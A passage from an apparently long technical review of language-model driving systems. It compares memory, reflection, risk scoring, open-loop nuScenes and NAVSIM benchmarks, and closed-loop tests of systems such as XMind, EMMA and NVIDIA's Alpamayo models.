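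With a larger memory that included the test town, the small model reached 83.1, slightly above GPT-4's 81.3. The routes in that town are short, though, averaging 70 metres.

The system also has to find the right cases. Mei and colleagues noticed that full scene descriptions contain so much standard wording that an embedding model can give very different scenes similar embeddings. They therefore search with a compressed caption that gives only each important object's type, lane and distance. DiLu may have the same problem because its sentences follow a fixed template, and "distance 30 metres" is nearly the same text as "distance 3 metres".

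### What reflection adds

Fewer experiments isolate reflection, and their results are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues began with 20 memories and added either 12 decisions from successful runs, 6 corrections from crashes, or both. The figures are the number of decisions before a collision, up to 30:

| Memory | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 initial memories | 3.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
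| With 12 successes | 7.0 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| With 6 corrections | 7.75 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| With both | 7.8 | 24.5 | 30.0 |

Six corrections helped about as much as twelve successes, so each correction may help more than each success. But adding the corrections to a memory that already held the successes did not change the median. Most of DiLu's improvement may therefore not depend on GPT-4's reviews of mistakes, since good decisions can be saved without them. Every row after the first also has more than the initial 20 memories, and the larger number alone could help.

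Hu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. In their system, one language model scores each decision and another explains what went wrong and what to do instead. They gave the driver five randomly chosen memories that had not gone through this review, and then five that had. The median run length rose from 5 decisions to 14, and the average from 9.5 to 17.5. The number of memories was the same, so any real difference must come from their quality. But each group had only ten runs, and in both groups some runs ended within four decisions while others lasted the full 30.

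If the unreviewed memories included bad decisions, simply removing those decisions might also explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the driver would have improved as much if a program had deleted every memory that came from a crash.

In LeapAD, after an accident, GPT-4 analyses the moments before it and adds corrected decisions to the memory. Mei and colleagues tested this on routes where the car had scored below 50, and the average score rose over several rounds. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because CARLA's traffic is partly random, as they acknowledge, and a route that scores badly once will often score better on a second try. A fair test would have repeated the same routes without reflection.

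Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *KoMA*, extended reflection to decisions that did not end in a crash. Their cars have to join a motorway from a slip road, with two GPT-4 drivers among five ordinary simulated ones. Before acting, each driver sets a goal and then a plan. A program scores every action for safety on a scale from 0 to 10, based on the time to collision afterwards:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{TTC} \le 1.5 \text{ s} \\ \dfrac{20\,(\text{TTC} - 1.5)}{3} & 1.5 \text{ s} < \text{TTC} < 3 \text{ s} \\ 10 & \text{TTC} \ge 3 \text{ s} \end{cases}$$

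A second score compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles, because a driver can be safe but make little or no progress. A very low score or a sudden drop leads to a review. The two GPT-4 drivers share one memory, so each can retrieve what the other has learned.

On 20 test scenes, KoMA's success rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent after 40 practice rounds. When Jiang and colleagues ran DiLu on the same task, its rate rose from 40 to 50 per cent. The final gap is only four scenes, and the two systems also plan differently, so the result is weak evidence about reflection itself. Sharing memories between cars seems to have helped, since KoMA reached only 45 per cent when each car kept its own. Memories from the slip road also raised the success rate at a roundabout from 60 to 80 per cent.

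Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with other language models. GPT-3.5 and three small open models each gained 15 percentage points, while GPT-4 gained 40. A stronger model may write better lessons or make better use of them, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

An untrained reinforcement learning system succeeded in 45 per cent of the merging runs, more than GPT-4 did without memory. The untrained system's choices were close to random, so merging runs must often succeed by chance.

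### Calculated risk

Other researchers added calculations about danger to the prompt, alongside or instead of past cases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDrive*, divide the area around the car into a grid. For each point they multiply the cost of hitting whatever is there by a value that represents the driver's belief that the car could end up there. That value is highest close to the car and along its path. The total is

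$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{grid points}} \text{cost} \times \text{belief}$$

They do the same for the vehicles behind, except that their own car is now the one that might be hit. The program then describes each nearby vehicle to GPT-4 as a low, medium or high risk.

They gave SafeDrive an open-loop test on single moments from recorded German traffic. Each cell gives the percentage of choices judged safe, then the percentage that matched what the human driver did next:

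| Recorded traffic | GPT-4 alone | With memory | With risk scores | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 77 / 68 | 86 / 82 | 95 / 63 | 100 / 86 |
| Motorways | 77 / 70 | 82 / 87 | 100 / 61 | 100 / 86 |
| Roundabouts | 69 / 54 | 81 / 77 | 100 / 69 | 100 / 85 |

The risk scores contributed most to safety, while memory did most to make GPT-4 choose as people do. Memory's effect would be expected, because SafeDrive reviews any decision that differs from the human driver's and treats the human's choice as correct. The safety results are less reliable than they look, because a choice counts as safe if it would not have disrupted other vehicles, and recorded vehicles cannot react. SafeDrive also needs about 19 to 24 seconds per response.

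Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Hybrid-Driving*, replace DiLu's stored reasoning with statistics about what tends to happen next. They first had a car take random actions in highway-env for about 100,000 frames. They reduced each scene to four danger levels, one each for the traffic ahead, behind, to the left and to the right, and linked the scenes into a knowledge graph. Each link records how often an action led from one scene to another. When GPT-3.5 drives, the program finds the most similar scene in the graph and calculates the risk of each action:

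$$\text{risk}_a = \frac{\sum_j f_{a,j}\, r_j}{\sum_j f_{a,j}}$$

Here $f_{a,j}$ is the number of times that action $a$ led to scene $j$, and $r_j$ is the danger in that scene. If slowing down led 80 times to a scene with a danger of 0.5 and 20 times to one with a danger of 2, the risk of slowing down is 0.8. Separately, hand-written driving rules remove unreasonable actions before the list goes to GPT-3.5.

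Wang and colleagues ran each version 40 times on the four-lane motorway from DiLu's main test. GPT-3.5 alone succeeded in 7.5 per cent of runs. Adding the graph raised this to 17.5 per cent, adding the rules raised it to 50 per cent, and adding both raised it to 80 per cent. In the densest traffic, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 7.5 per cent of runs alone, 15 per cent with either the graph or the rules, and 45 per cent with both.

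The 80 per cent is higher than DiLu's 70, though Wang and colleagues appear to have taken DiLu's figure from the original paper rather than rerunning DiLu. More importantly, GPT-3.5's common sense may have contributed a lot to the 80 per cent or almost nothing, because the rules and the graph together can already rule out bad actions and rank the rest. A program could simply take the permitted action with the lowest risk, and Wang and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

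### Finding the decision that caused a crash

In DiLu's reflection step, GPT-4 looks for the cause of a dangerous situation in the reasoning that GPT-3.5 wrote. Wen and colleagues write that these step-by-step answers make such causes easy to find. This works only if the written reasoning produced the decision, and other researchers have since tested that link by altering the text.

In the crash with the car alongside, the assumption is at least believable, since GPT-3.5 wrote that the distance was appropriate and then changed lane. Another of DiLu's printed examples is less clear. GPT-3.5 writes that 29.55 metres is larger than its preferred following distance of 30 metres, so it can keep its speed. It then writes that it could also move safely to the right, and does so, without giving a reason for choosing this over staying in lane. If the lane change had caused a crash, a reviewer would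 probably have noticed the wrong comparison. But that mistake is in the argument for keeping speed, and the car changed lane instead.

Reflection can improve driving even when its diagnosis of the mistake is wrong, because the memory still stores the scene with a better action, which the model can copy on later drives. Gains from reflection are therefore not evidence that the original reasoning was a faithful explanation.

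A crash may also result from a decision several steps earlier. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to systems like DiLu, and it is one reason KoMA scores every action. But KoMA's safety score measures how close the danger is, so it may fall only once the car is already in danger. For example, a change into a lane that is about to be blocked may score ten out of ten, and the hard braking three seconds later may score zero.

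XMind, which Guo and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for the cause by experiment. It saves the state of the simulator during a run and, after a crash, works backwards to find the last moment when the car could still have avoided the crash. At each saved moment it tries every available action and then lets a simple driving program take over. One such program follows the car ahead at a safe distance, and the other always takes the least risky option. The test covers four seconds and four versions of the traffic, one unchanged and three with small changes to how the other vehicles move.

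Let $q(a)$ be the share of the four versions in which neither program avoids a collision after action $a$. The action is recoverable if $q(a) = 0$ and dangerous if $q(a) \ge 0.5$. Otherwise it is uncertain. Among the recoverable actions, XMind prefers

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, p(a) - 0.5\,\hat{r}(a) \,\right]$$

where $p(a)$ is how far the car gets and $\hat{r}(a)$ is the average of the highest risk it meets on the way. The program saves the moment only if it had both recoverable and dangerous actions, since otherwise the choice made no clear difference. A language model then writes the lesson, with the test results in front of it.

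XMind also uses memories more sparingly. GPT-6-Astra first decides without any stored cases. If a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, the program looks up the best-matching case. If that case favours a different action, the program gives the model the evidence and the model decides again. In one example, the model first chose to slow down behind a vehicle close ahead. In the retrieved case, moving right had avoided a collision in all four versions of the traffic, while every other action had led to one. GPT-6-Astra then moved right instead.

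Guo and colleagues ran XMind and three earlier systems with GPT-6-Astra, 90 times each in every setting. On a five-lane motorway with dense traffic, XMind succeeded in 83.3 per cent of runs, KoMA (with a single driver) in 60.0 and DiLu in 46.7. RESPOND, which retrieves cases by the pattern of risk around the car, succeeded in 76.7 per cent, or six fewer runs than XMind. XMind also drove more slowly than DiLu in all three settings, at about 11 m/s against 13 to 15, and lower speeds make collisions easier to avoid.

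They then took XMind apart, using different random traffic in the same dense setting. The first two rows are the results already given for the model without stored cases:

| What GPT-6-Astra receives | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| The current moment only | 50.0% |
| The two previous moments as well | 66.7% |
| Retrieved lessons, without the simulator tests | 78.9% |
| Retrieved lessons, with the simulator tests | 83.3% |
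| The same, with lessons from matching traffic | 90.0% |

Retrieved lessons raised the success rate by 12 percentage points even when the model had chosen the better action by reflection alone. Testing the alternatives in the simulator added another 4.4 points, or four runs in 90. The method of searching the memory mattered at least as much. When the program used tested lessons but searched only by text similarity, as DiLu does, the success rate was 73.3 per cent.

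In the first row, GPT-6-Astra with no memory did slightly better than it had with DiLu's memory. Guo and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the random traffic differed. Still, DiLu's memory helped GPT-3.5 a lot, and these results show no such benefit for the much stronger GPT-6-Astra.

These motorway results come from a simulator in which the other vehicles follow simple rules and nobody signals. To test whether lessons from the simulator carried over to real traffic, Guo and colleagues gave XMind 30 memories from it and tested the system on 231 dangerous events from recordings, such as a car cutting in. At each decision, they simulated the outcomes of the model's choice and the human driver's, and compared the highest risk in each. In two of the three sets of recordings, GPT-6-Astra lowered the risk by 1.7 and 7.4 per cent without the memories and by 3.6 and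 9.1 per cent with them. In the third set, the model did slightly worse with the memories, because they led it to make two extra lane changes and once to keep its speed when it had first chosen to slow down.

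## Tests on recorded drives

Traffic in a simulator follows simple rules, so researchers have also tested language model drivers on recordings of real streets. They most often use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes filmed by six cameras around the car. At each test moment, the model plans the next three seconds of driving, and researchers score the plan by its displacement error.

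Language model drivers soon did about as well on this test as specialised planners, and sometimes better. But a small network that receives only the car's own motion and a route command, with no camera images or list of objects, also does about as well.

### GPT-Driver writes its path as text

*GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to plan a car's trajectory as text. UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, detected objects and predicted their movements, and a program wrote these out as text. GPT-3.5 received this text but no images. For example, "adult at (-1.21,6.78)" places a pedestrian 6.78 metres ahead and 1.21 metres to the left. The prompt also contained the ego state, a goal such as "RIGHT", and the car's positions over the previous two seconds. The output gave the objects that mattered, their likely effects, a high-level decision and six pairs of coordinates, half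 a second apart.

GPT-3.5's tokeniser splits 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", so the model settles the metres first and the centimetres second. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned it on human driving by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\hat{w}_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correct answer and the other $w$ are the tokens before it. They argue that this works better for distant positions than ordinary regression, which has to fit values from 0 to over 50 metres at once. It also has a drawback, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, point out: the loss takes no account of distance. If the correct position is 31.5, then 31.4 and 21.4 are both simply wrong.

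GPT-3.5 also learned to write reasoning text, from examples that a program generated. The program extended the car's path from its current speed and acceleration, then listed the objects that would get in the way. The "thoughts" in the training data therefore come from a geometric rule that takes no account of why the human driver acted. They also don't always match the path they accompany. In the paper's example of a correct answer, the decision is to turn right "with a constant speed", but the coordinates show the car speeding up from about 2.3 to 3.7 m/s.

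GPT-Driver's average error was 0.84 metres, against 1.03 for UniAD, but its planned paths led to collisions slightly more often, at 0.44 per cent against 0.31.

The same paper gives GPT-Driver's error as 0.44 metres, because there are two ways to calculate the average. UniAD's developers average the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds. The developers of ST-P3, an earlier network, first average the errors at all the steps up to each of those times, so small early errors lower the later figures. By ST-P3's method, which most later papers use, GPT-Driver did worse than VAD, a network without a language model that had an error of 0.37 metres.

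Mao and colleagues also trained both systems on a tenth of the training scenes. GPT-Driver's error rose to 1.20 metres and UniAD's to 1.80, which they take as evidence that the language model generalises better. But GPT-Driver's prompt gives the car's speed and recent path as numbers, and a model may not need many examples to learn to continue a path.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 planned paths badly. With at most five worked examples in the prompt, its error was 3.17 metres and its collision rate 5.3 per cent. It could not plan accurately from what it had learned about roads in text, and had to be fine-tuned to copy human drivers.

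The approach is still in use. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) keeps GPT-Driver's task and dataset but replaces GPT-3.5 with open Qwen3 models. It trains a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one.

### Agent-Driver adds tools and memory

*A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (2023), from several of the same researchers, introduced Agent-Driver. GPT-Driver received one fixed description of the scene, but Agent-Driver collects information through function calls, in which the language model names a program and the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. The system also has a memory of common-sense knowledge and past driving experience. The model then reasons about the scene, chooses a manoeuvre, writes a trajectory and checks its own plan, whereas DiLu reflected only after the drive.

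The paper reports an improvement of more than 30 per cent over the best earlier methods on nuScenes and describes closed-loop tests. The nuScenes result shows that the whole system imitates human paths more closely, but doesn't by itself show whether common sense was the cause.

### EMMA puts everything except images into text

GPT-Driver depended on another network to find objects, but Waymo's EMMA works directly from camera images and handles everything else as text. Hwang and colleagues chose to write locations as ordinary decimal numbers, rather than the special tokens some earlier systems used, so that every task could draw on what Gemini had already learned. With different prompts, the same model can list nearby vehicles as boxes, trace the lanes ahead or judge whether the road is blocked. Training on several of these tasks together improved object detection by about 5.5 per cent. The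 gain in planning was 1.4 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

One of their printed prompts shows how far a planner could get from the text alone. The car is pulling away, and its listed speed has reached 3.98 m/s, rising by about 0.33 m/s every fifth of a second. That is an acceleration of roughly 1.7 m/s². If it continues, then after one second the car will have moved

$$3.98 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.7 \times 1^2 \approx 4.8 \text{ metres}$$

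EMMA's answer is 4.73 metres. After five seconds, the formula gives about 41 metres, while EMMA plans 32. The model has therefore learned something more than the formula, though perhaps only that cars don't keep accelerating.

On nuScenes, EMMA had an average error of 0.32 metres, one of the best results at the time. A version that Hwang and colleagues trained from random weights instead of Gemini's had an error of 0.37 metres. Gemini's earlier training, the supposed source of EMMA's common sense, therefore reduced the error by only five centimetres on this test. A version trained first on 24 million of Waymo's own driving scenarios reached 0.29 metres. None of these versions wrote reasoning text, and Hwang and colleagues measured the gains they report from such text on Waymo's internal data.

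The EMMA paper's most relevant evidence for the first claim, about unusual situations, is a set of pictures. In them, EMMA plans to slow down for a squirrel, which it was never trained to detect, and to change lanes to avoid a ladder on a motorway. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can respond sensibly to a rare object but not how often it does. The paper also shows failures, including one in which EMMA leaves too little room beside a motorbike.

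### The ego-state shortcut

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network called Ego-MLP, whose only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". Its average error on nuScenes was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which used six cameras, and 0.32 for EMMA.

To test which inputs VAD relied on, Li and colleagues gave it blank camera images. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed in its input, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The cameras mattered much more in a version whose planner did not receive the ego state. Blank images raised that version's error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres.

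Unlike VAD, GPT-Driver and EMMA are language models, but they receive the same kind of information, along with the car's recent path. Li and colleagues question the use of that path because a human driver produced it. A planner controlling a car would have to continue from its own past driving, including any mistakes.

The shortcut works because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ with a gentle acceleration $a$, and the planner assumes that its speed will not change. After $t$ seconds the error is

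$$\left(vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\right) - vt = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

If the speed is constant, $a$ is zero and the plan has no error, whether the car is travelling at 20 km/h or 100. With an acceleration of 0.2 m/s², the errors after one, two and three seconds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, an average of 0.47. A planner that is also given the acceleration can add the missing term, and its error stays at zero as long as the acceleration stays constant, even without any information about lanes, traffic lights or other cars.

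Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and the light ahead turns red. After one second, the human driver starts braking at 3 m/s². A planner that ignores the light matches the driver for the first second, but is 1.5 metres too far ahead after two seconds and 6 metres after three. The average error of 2.5 metres is large, and following the plan could kill someone. But if only one test moment in 50 is like this, ignoring every red light adds five centimetres to the overall average error, as much as EMMA gained from Gemini's training.

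The collision rates in these papers are unreliable. Recorded vehicles never react to the plan, and Li and colleagues found that the software usually used to calculate the rates also ignored changes in the car's heading, which causes errors in turns. They therefore measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's paths did so in 2.93 per cent of cases, VAD's in 2.47 and UniAD's in 1.72, although UniAD's displacement error was almost twice Ego-MLP's.

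UniAD also has an optional step that moves its path away from other vehicles. This reduced collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The new measure's weakness is that it favours plans in which the car barely moves, since these rarely cross a road edge.

Displacement error can even rise when a planner gains a useful ability. When Li and colleagues taught their simple planner to recognise the map, its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Turns made up only 13 per cent of the test, so the overall average did not show the improvement.

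### The same comparison in 2026

Winter and colleagues made a similar comparison for GridDriver, their model that reads the scene as a grid seen from above. They also listed published results for OpenDriveVLA, a driving VLA, including a version with half a billion parameters:

| Planner on nuScenes | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.61 m | 0.22% |
| Network with ego state only | 0.32 m | 0.11% |
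| GridDriver, with ego state | 0.33 m | 0.10% |
| GridDriver, no explicit ego state | 0.47 m | 0.15% |
| OpenDriveVLA-0.5B, with ego state | 0.35 m | 0.09% |
| OpenDriveVLA-0.5B, no explicit ego state | 0.75 m | 0.24% |

When GridDriver is given the ego state, its error is within a centimetre of that of a network that receives no information about the road. Its error of 0.47 metres without an explicit ego-state input is better evidence that it uses the scene, because this is clearly lower than the error from assuming constant velocity. However, the network that builds the grid still receives 18 numbers about the car's own motion, and Winter and colleagues warn that the ego state can reach the planner this way.

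The constant-velocity error is lower than the 0.83 metres that Li and colleagues found for driving straight on at the current speed. This may be partly because Li and colleagues left out moments less than three seconds from the end of a recording, while Winter and colleagues' scoring counts each missing step as an error of zero.

Some newer systems have much lower reported errors. Winter and colleagues list DriveIK's error as 6 centimetres, though they could not verify that its scoring matched theirs. The collision rate for DriveIK's planned paths was 0.09 per cent, almost the same as GridDriver's, even though GridDriver's error was 33 centimetres.

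### What NAVSIM changes

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also uses recorded drives but doesn't require the model to copy the human's path. The model plans four seconds of driving. A program then simulates a car following that plan while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score in the first version, called PDMS, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

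NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero. The other terms are progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and gets full marks for everything else scores $(4 + 5 + 2)/12$, or about 92 per cent, even if the human driver took another route.

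Simple extrapolation does badly on NAVSIM. In Winter and colleagues' results, constant velocity scores 20.7 per cent and GridDriver 87.9, a much wider gap than on nuScenes. Some of the difference may come from the choice of scenes rather than the formula. Winter and colleagues give no NAVSIM score for a network that sees only the ego state. Such a network would be a harder baseline to beat because it can learn, for example, that a braking car usually keeps braking.

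Chen and colleagues used NAVSIM to study how training on one recorded path per scene narrows the range of plans a model produces. They drew eight plans for the same situation from each of two driving VLAs. After four seconds, one model's plans ended an average of only 0.20 metres apart and the other's 0.33 metres, even though several routes could be feasible. Their own model, Curious-VLA, is trained on additional paths approved by the PDMS scorer, then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the same score. It reached 90.3 per cent on NAVSIM, partly because it was trained directly on that score.

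In the first version, each plan is still a single attempt from a position the human driver reached. The second version also scores compliance with traffic rules and lane keeping, and it adds a second stage in which the model plans again from prepared follow-up situations. Situations close to where its first plan ended count more, so the test approximates the consequences of the model's own decisions.

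On the difficult scenes used for this test, GridDriver's lane-keeping score was 94.9 per cent in the first stage and 47.0 per cent in the second. Its overall score was 28.2 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for driving at constant velocity.

The ranking of the systems also changed. Winter and colleagues list five systems on both versions, not counting constant velocity. Of these, DriveVLA-W0 came first on the original test with 88.4 per cent and last on the newer one with 24.4 per cent. All five scored within two points of each other on the original, so small differences there are a poor guide to which system performs better after its first plan.

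### Predicting closed-loop results

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *CogDriver*, compare the displacement errors of several systems with their closed-loop results. Both sets of figures come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. These are five of the systems:

| System | Displacement error | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 63.5 | 35.0% |
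| CogDriver | 0.63 m | 78.2 | 56.9% |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 | 33.1% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 | 0.0% |

DriveAdapter's displacement error is more than a third larger than UniAD-Base's, but it succeeds on twice as many routes. DriveTransformer and CogDriver differ by one centimetre in displacement error and by 22 percentage points in success rate.

Liu and colleagues report both displacement error and driving score for 11 systems. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. Without the two systems that have the largest errors, it falls to about 0.1. A very large displacement error is therefore a warning sign, but among reasonably accurate planners, displacement error is almost no help in predicting which one drives best.

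AD-MLP plans using only the car's own state and past path, and Ego-MLP is a simplified version of it. On nuScenes, AD-MLP matched the best planners of its time. On Bench2Drive, AD-MLP has by far the largest displacement error and fails every route, so the shortcut depends on test data in which most of the driving is easy to extrapolate.

NAVSIM's scores should be a better guide than displacement error, because they penalise leaving the road but not taking a safe path that differs from the human driver's. Nobody yet knows how well these scores predict GridDriver's closed-loop driving. Winter and colleagues have run GridDriver on a research vehicle in real traffic, but it only displayed its plans and did not control the car.

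## Tests in which the model's plan moves the car

Researchers have run closed-loop tests on several language model drivers, first in the CARLA simulator and later in reconstructions of real streets.

### From LMDrive to Bench2Drive

Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) built LMDrive, one of the first systems in which a language model drove in CARLA from raw sensor data. An encoder turned camera images and lidar readings into tokens. The language model took these as input along with an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction", and a small adapter converted its output into future positions for the car, which a controller then followed. LMDrive used language only for instructions and wrote no reasoning text.

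The best version scored 36 out of 100 on LangAuto, a test that the same researchers designed, and completed less than half of the route on average. A version whose language model started from random weights scored about 11, so the earlier training on text and images helped a lot. The test required the car to follow instructions in English, so it can't compare this system with planners that use no language.

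Bench2Drive does. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one event, such as a car cutting in. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *ORION* (2025) and *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) all describe language model drivers tested on it. DriveTransformer and TransFuser++ have no language model. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without an infraction:

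| System | Language model | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | No | 63.5 | 35.0% |
| ORION | Yes | 77.7 | 54.6% |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 78.8 | 57.7% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 84.2 | 67.3% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.1 | 67.3% |

SimLingo and TransFuser++ both learned by copying PDM-Lite, a hand-written driving program that reads exact positions from the simulator. ORION and DriveTransformer both learned from Bench2Drive's own recordings of a different expert driver. SimLingo, which has a language model, leads TransFuser++ by one point, and ORION, which also has one, leads DriveTransformer by 14. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the language model, because TransFuser++ has lidar and SimLingo doesn't, and ORION is a much larger model than DriveTransformer.

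How well a learner drives depends heavily on the experts it imitates. *LEAD* (2025) points out that these experts react to things the learner's sensors can't detect, such as a car hidden behind a lorry. *LEAD* narrowed that gap and then trained a newer TransFuser, still without a language model, to a driving score of 95.

### How the text can reach the path

When a delivery van blocks the lane, the model may write that it will pass on the left. Whether that sentence can affect how the car moves depends on the input to the component that produces the path.

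AutoVLA adds 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a small VLM. Each stands for half a second of movement, so ten of them make a five-second path. Because these tokens come after the reasoning text $z$, the probability of the $k$-th one is

$$P(a_k \mid o, z, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

The sentence about the van can make tokens that curve left more likely, but so can the camera images and ego state in $o$. AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple scenes, in which it writes no reasoning.

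In ORION, the language model answers questions about the scene and then produces one special planning token. The vector it computes at that token goes to a generative planner, which can produce several different paths for the same scene. The vector can carry information from the answers, because the model computes it after writing them, but it can also carry information straight from the images. Unlike AutoVLA's action tokens, ORION's planner has no direct access to the images, so any image information that bypasses the answers must reach it through the language model.

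SimLingo comments on the scene before it produces a path. In ordinary training data, a model can usually predict the expert's next move from the image alone, so it can ignore any accompanying words. Renz and colleagues therefore paired the same image with several instructions and simulated a suitable path for each one, including manoeuvres the expert would never have chosen. With this method, which they call action dreaming, the model has to use the instruction because the image no longer determines the path. This teaches the model to respond to a person's words, but doesn't guarantee that its own commentary affects the path.

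### Alpamayo's sentence and its path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models have two main parts. A vision-language backbone reads camera images and the car's recent motion and writes an explanation called a chain of causation. This is typically one sentence, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A separate network, the action expert, produces the trajectory.

The action expert starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a plan. The plan consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and a simple model of a moving vehicle converts them into positions. During training, the researchers mix the human driver's plan $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

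$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the human's plan. The network learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the plan. When it drives, it takes ten small steps in the direction it predicts:

$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v(a_t, o, z)$$

Here $v$ is the predicted direction, $o$ the images and past motion, and $z$ the chain of causation. Suppose the right acceleration is −2 m/s² and the random starting value is 1. The ideal direction is −3, so each step lowers the value by 0.3, and after ten steps it reaches −2.

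The action expert computes the direction from the backbone's stored state, so information about the delivery van could reach it through the sentence, the images or, to some extent, the car's recent slowing. Kim and colleagues estimated which tokens mattered most in Alpamayo 1.5. In the backbone's later layers, writing the sentence depended mainly on text tokens, while producing the path depended on a mixture of image, text and motion tokens.

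As in BDD-X, the sentences in the training data are still after-the-fact guesses about why a human driver acted. For *Alpamayo-R1*, the researchers chose a moment about half a second before a car changed its behaviour. Annotators, or more often a model such as GPT-5, listed possible causes visible in the previous two seconds and then used the next six seconds to identify the decision. Limiting the causes to those first two seconds stops an explanation from citing something that had not yet happened.

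While the action expert trains, its errors do not update the backbone. At that stage, the backbone learns to write sentences that match the labels, whether or not those sentences help the expert. Reinforcement learning later adds a reward for sentences that agree with the trajectory.

### The Alpamayo-R1 paper in AlpaSim

NVIDIA tests these models in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives. It reconstructs each scene in three dimensions, so it can draw what the cameras would see if the car left the recorded path. In the tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded movements, so a vehicle behind did not slow down if the car braked early.

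The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between events. An event is leaving the drivable area or coming too close to another road user, and each simulation stops at the first one. The researchers ignored events more than four metres from the recorded path, because the images become unreliable there.

They compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips to produce only a trajectory. The test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each:

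| Result | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score without rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The strongest result is that the car drove off the road in roughly eight scenes instead of thirteen. NVIDIA also reports 25 per cent fewer close encounters, but that is a difference of about one scene, well within the margins of error.

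The score in the last row hardly changed, which is odd. The paper counts driving off the road as an event in both scores, and Alpamayo-R1 left the road less often, so this score should have risen too. *Alpamayo-R1* does not explain the discrepancy.

The way the model produced its path had a much larger effect on the same score. Without rear-end encounters, the score rose from 0.59 ± 0.17 for a version that wrote its path as discrete tokens to 1.27 ± 0.34 for one that used an action expert. Both versions also received route information, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, how a model produces its path can matter at least as much as whether it writes a sentence first. Comparing two driving systems that differ in both respects can't separate the effects.

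### The released models

The released model differs from the one in the paper. NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1 after presenting it in January 2026. It notes that the released version was trained without reinforcement learning and takes no route input. That version has 10 billion parameters, whereas several of the paper's main results come from a model with half a billion.

Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026, with a newer backbone, reinforcement learning and support for navigation instructions. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the paper's headline gains, including a 12 per cent improvement in planning accuracy on difficult cases. Those gains don't describe Alpamayo 1.5. The 12 per cent comes from an open-loop test of the half-billion-parameter model, and the card still has a note to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model.

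NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it has a backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, and its training data include about 115,000 hours of driving video. It can use up to seven cameras, where the paper's experiments mostly used two. The score for Alpamayo 1 comes from a copy of NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, its model card, and those in the last two rows come from a comparison that NVIDIA published with Alpamayo 2 Super:

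| Model | Parameters | Scenes | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 910 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, on its model card | 10 billion | 910 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
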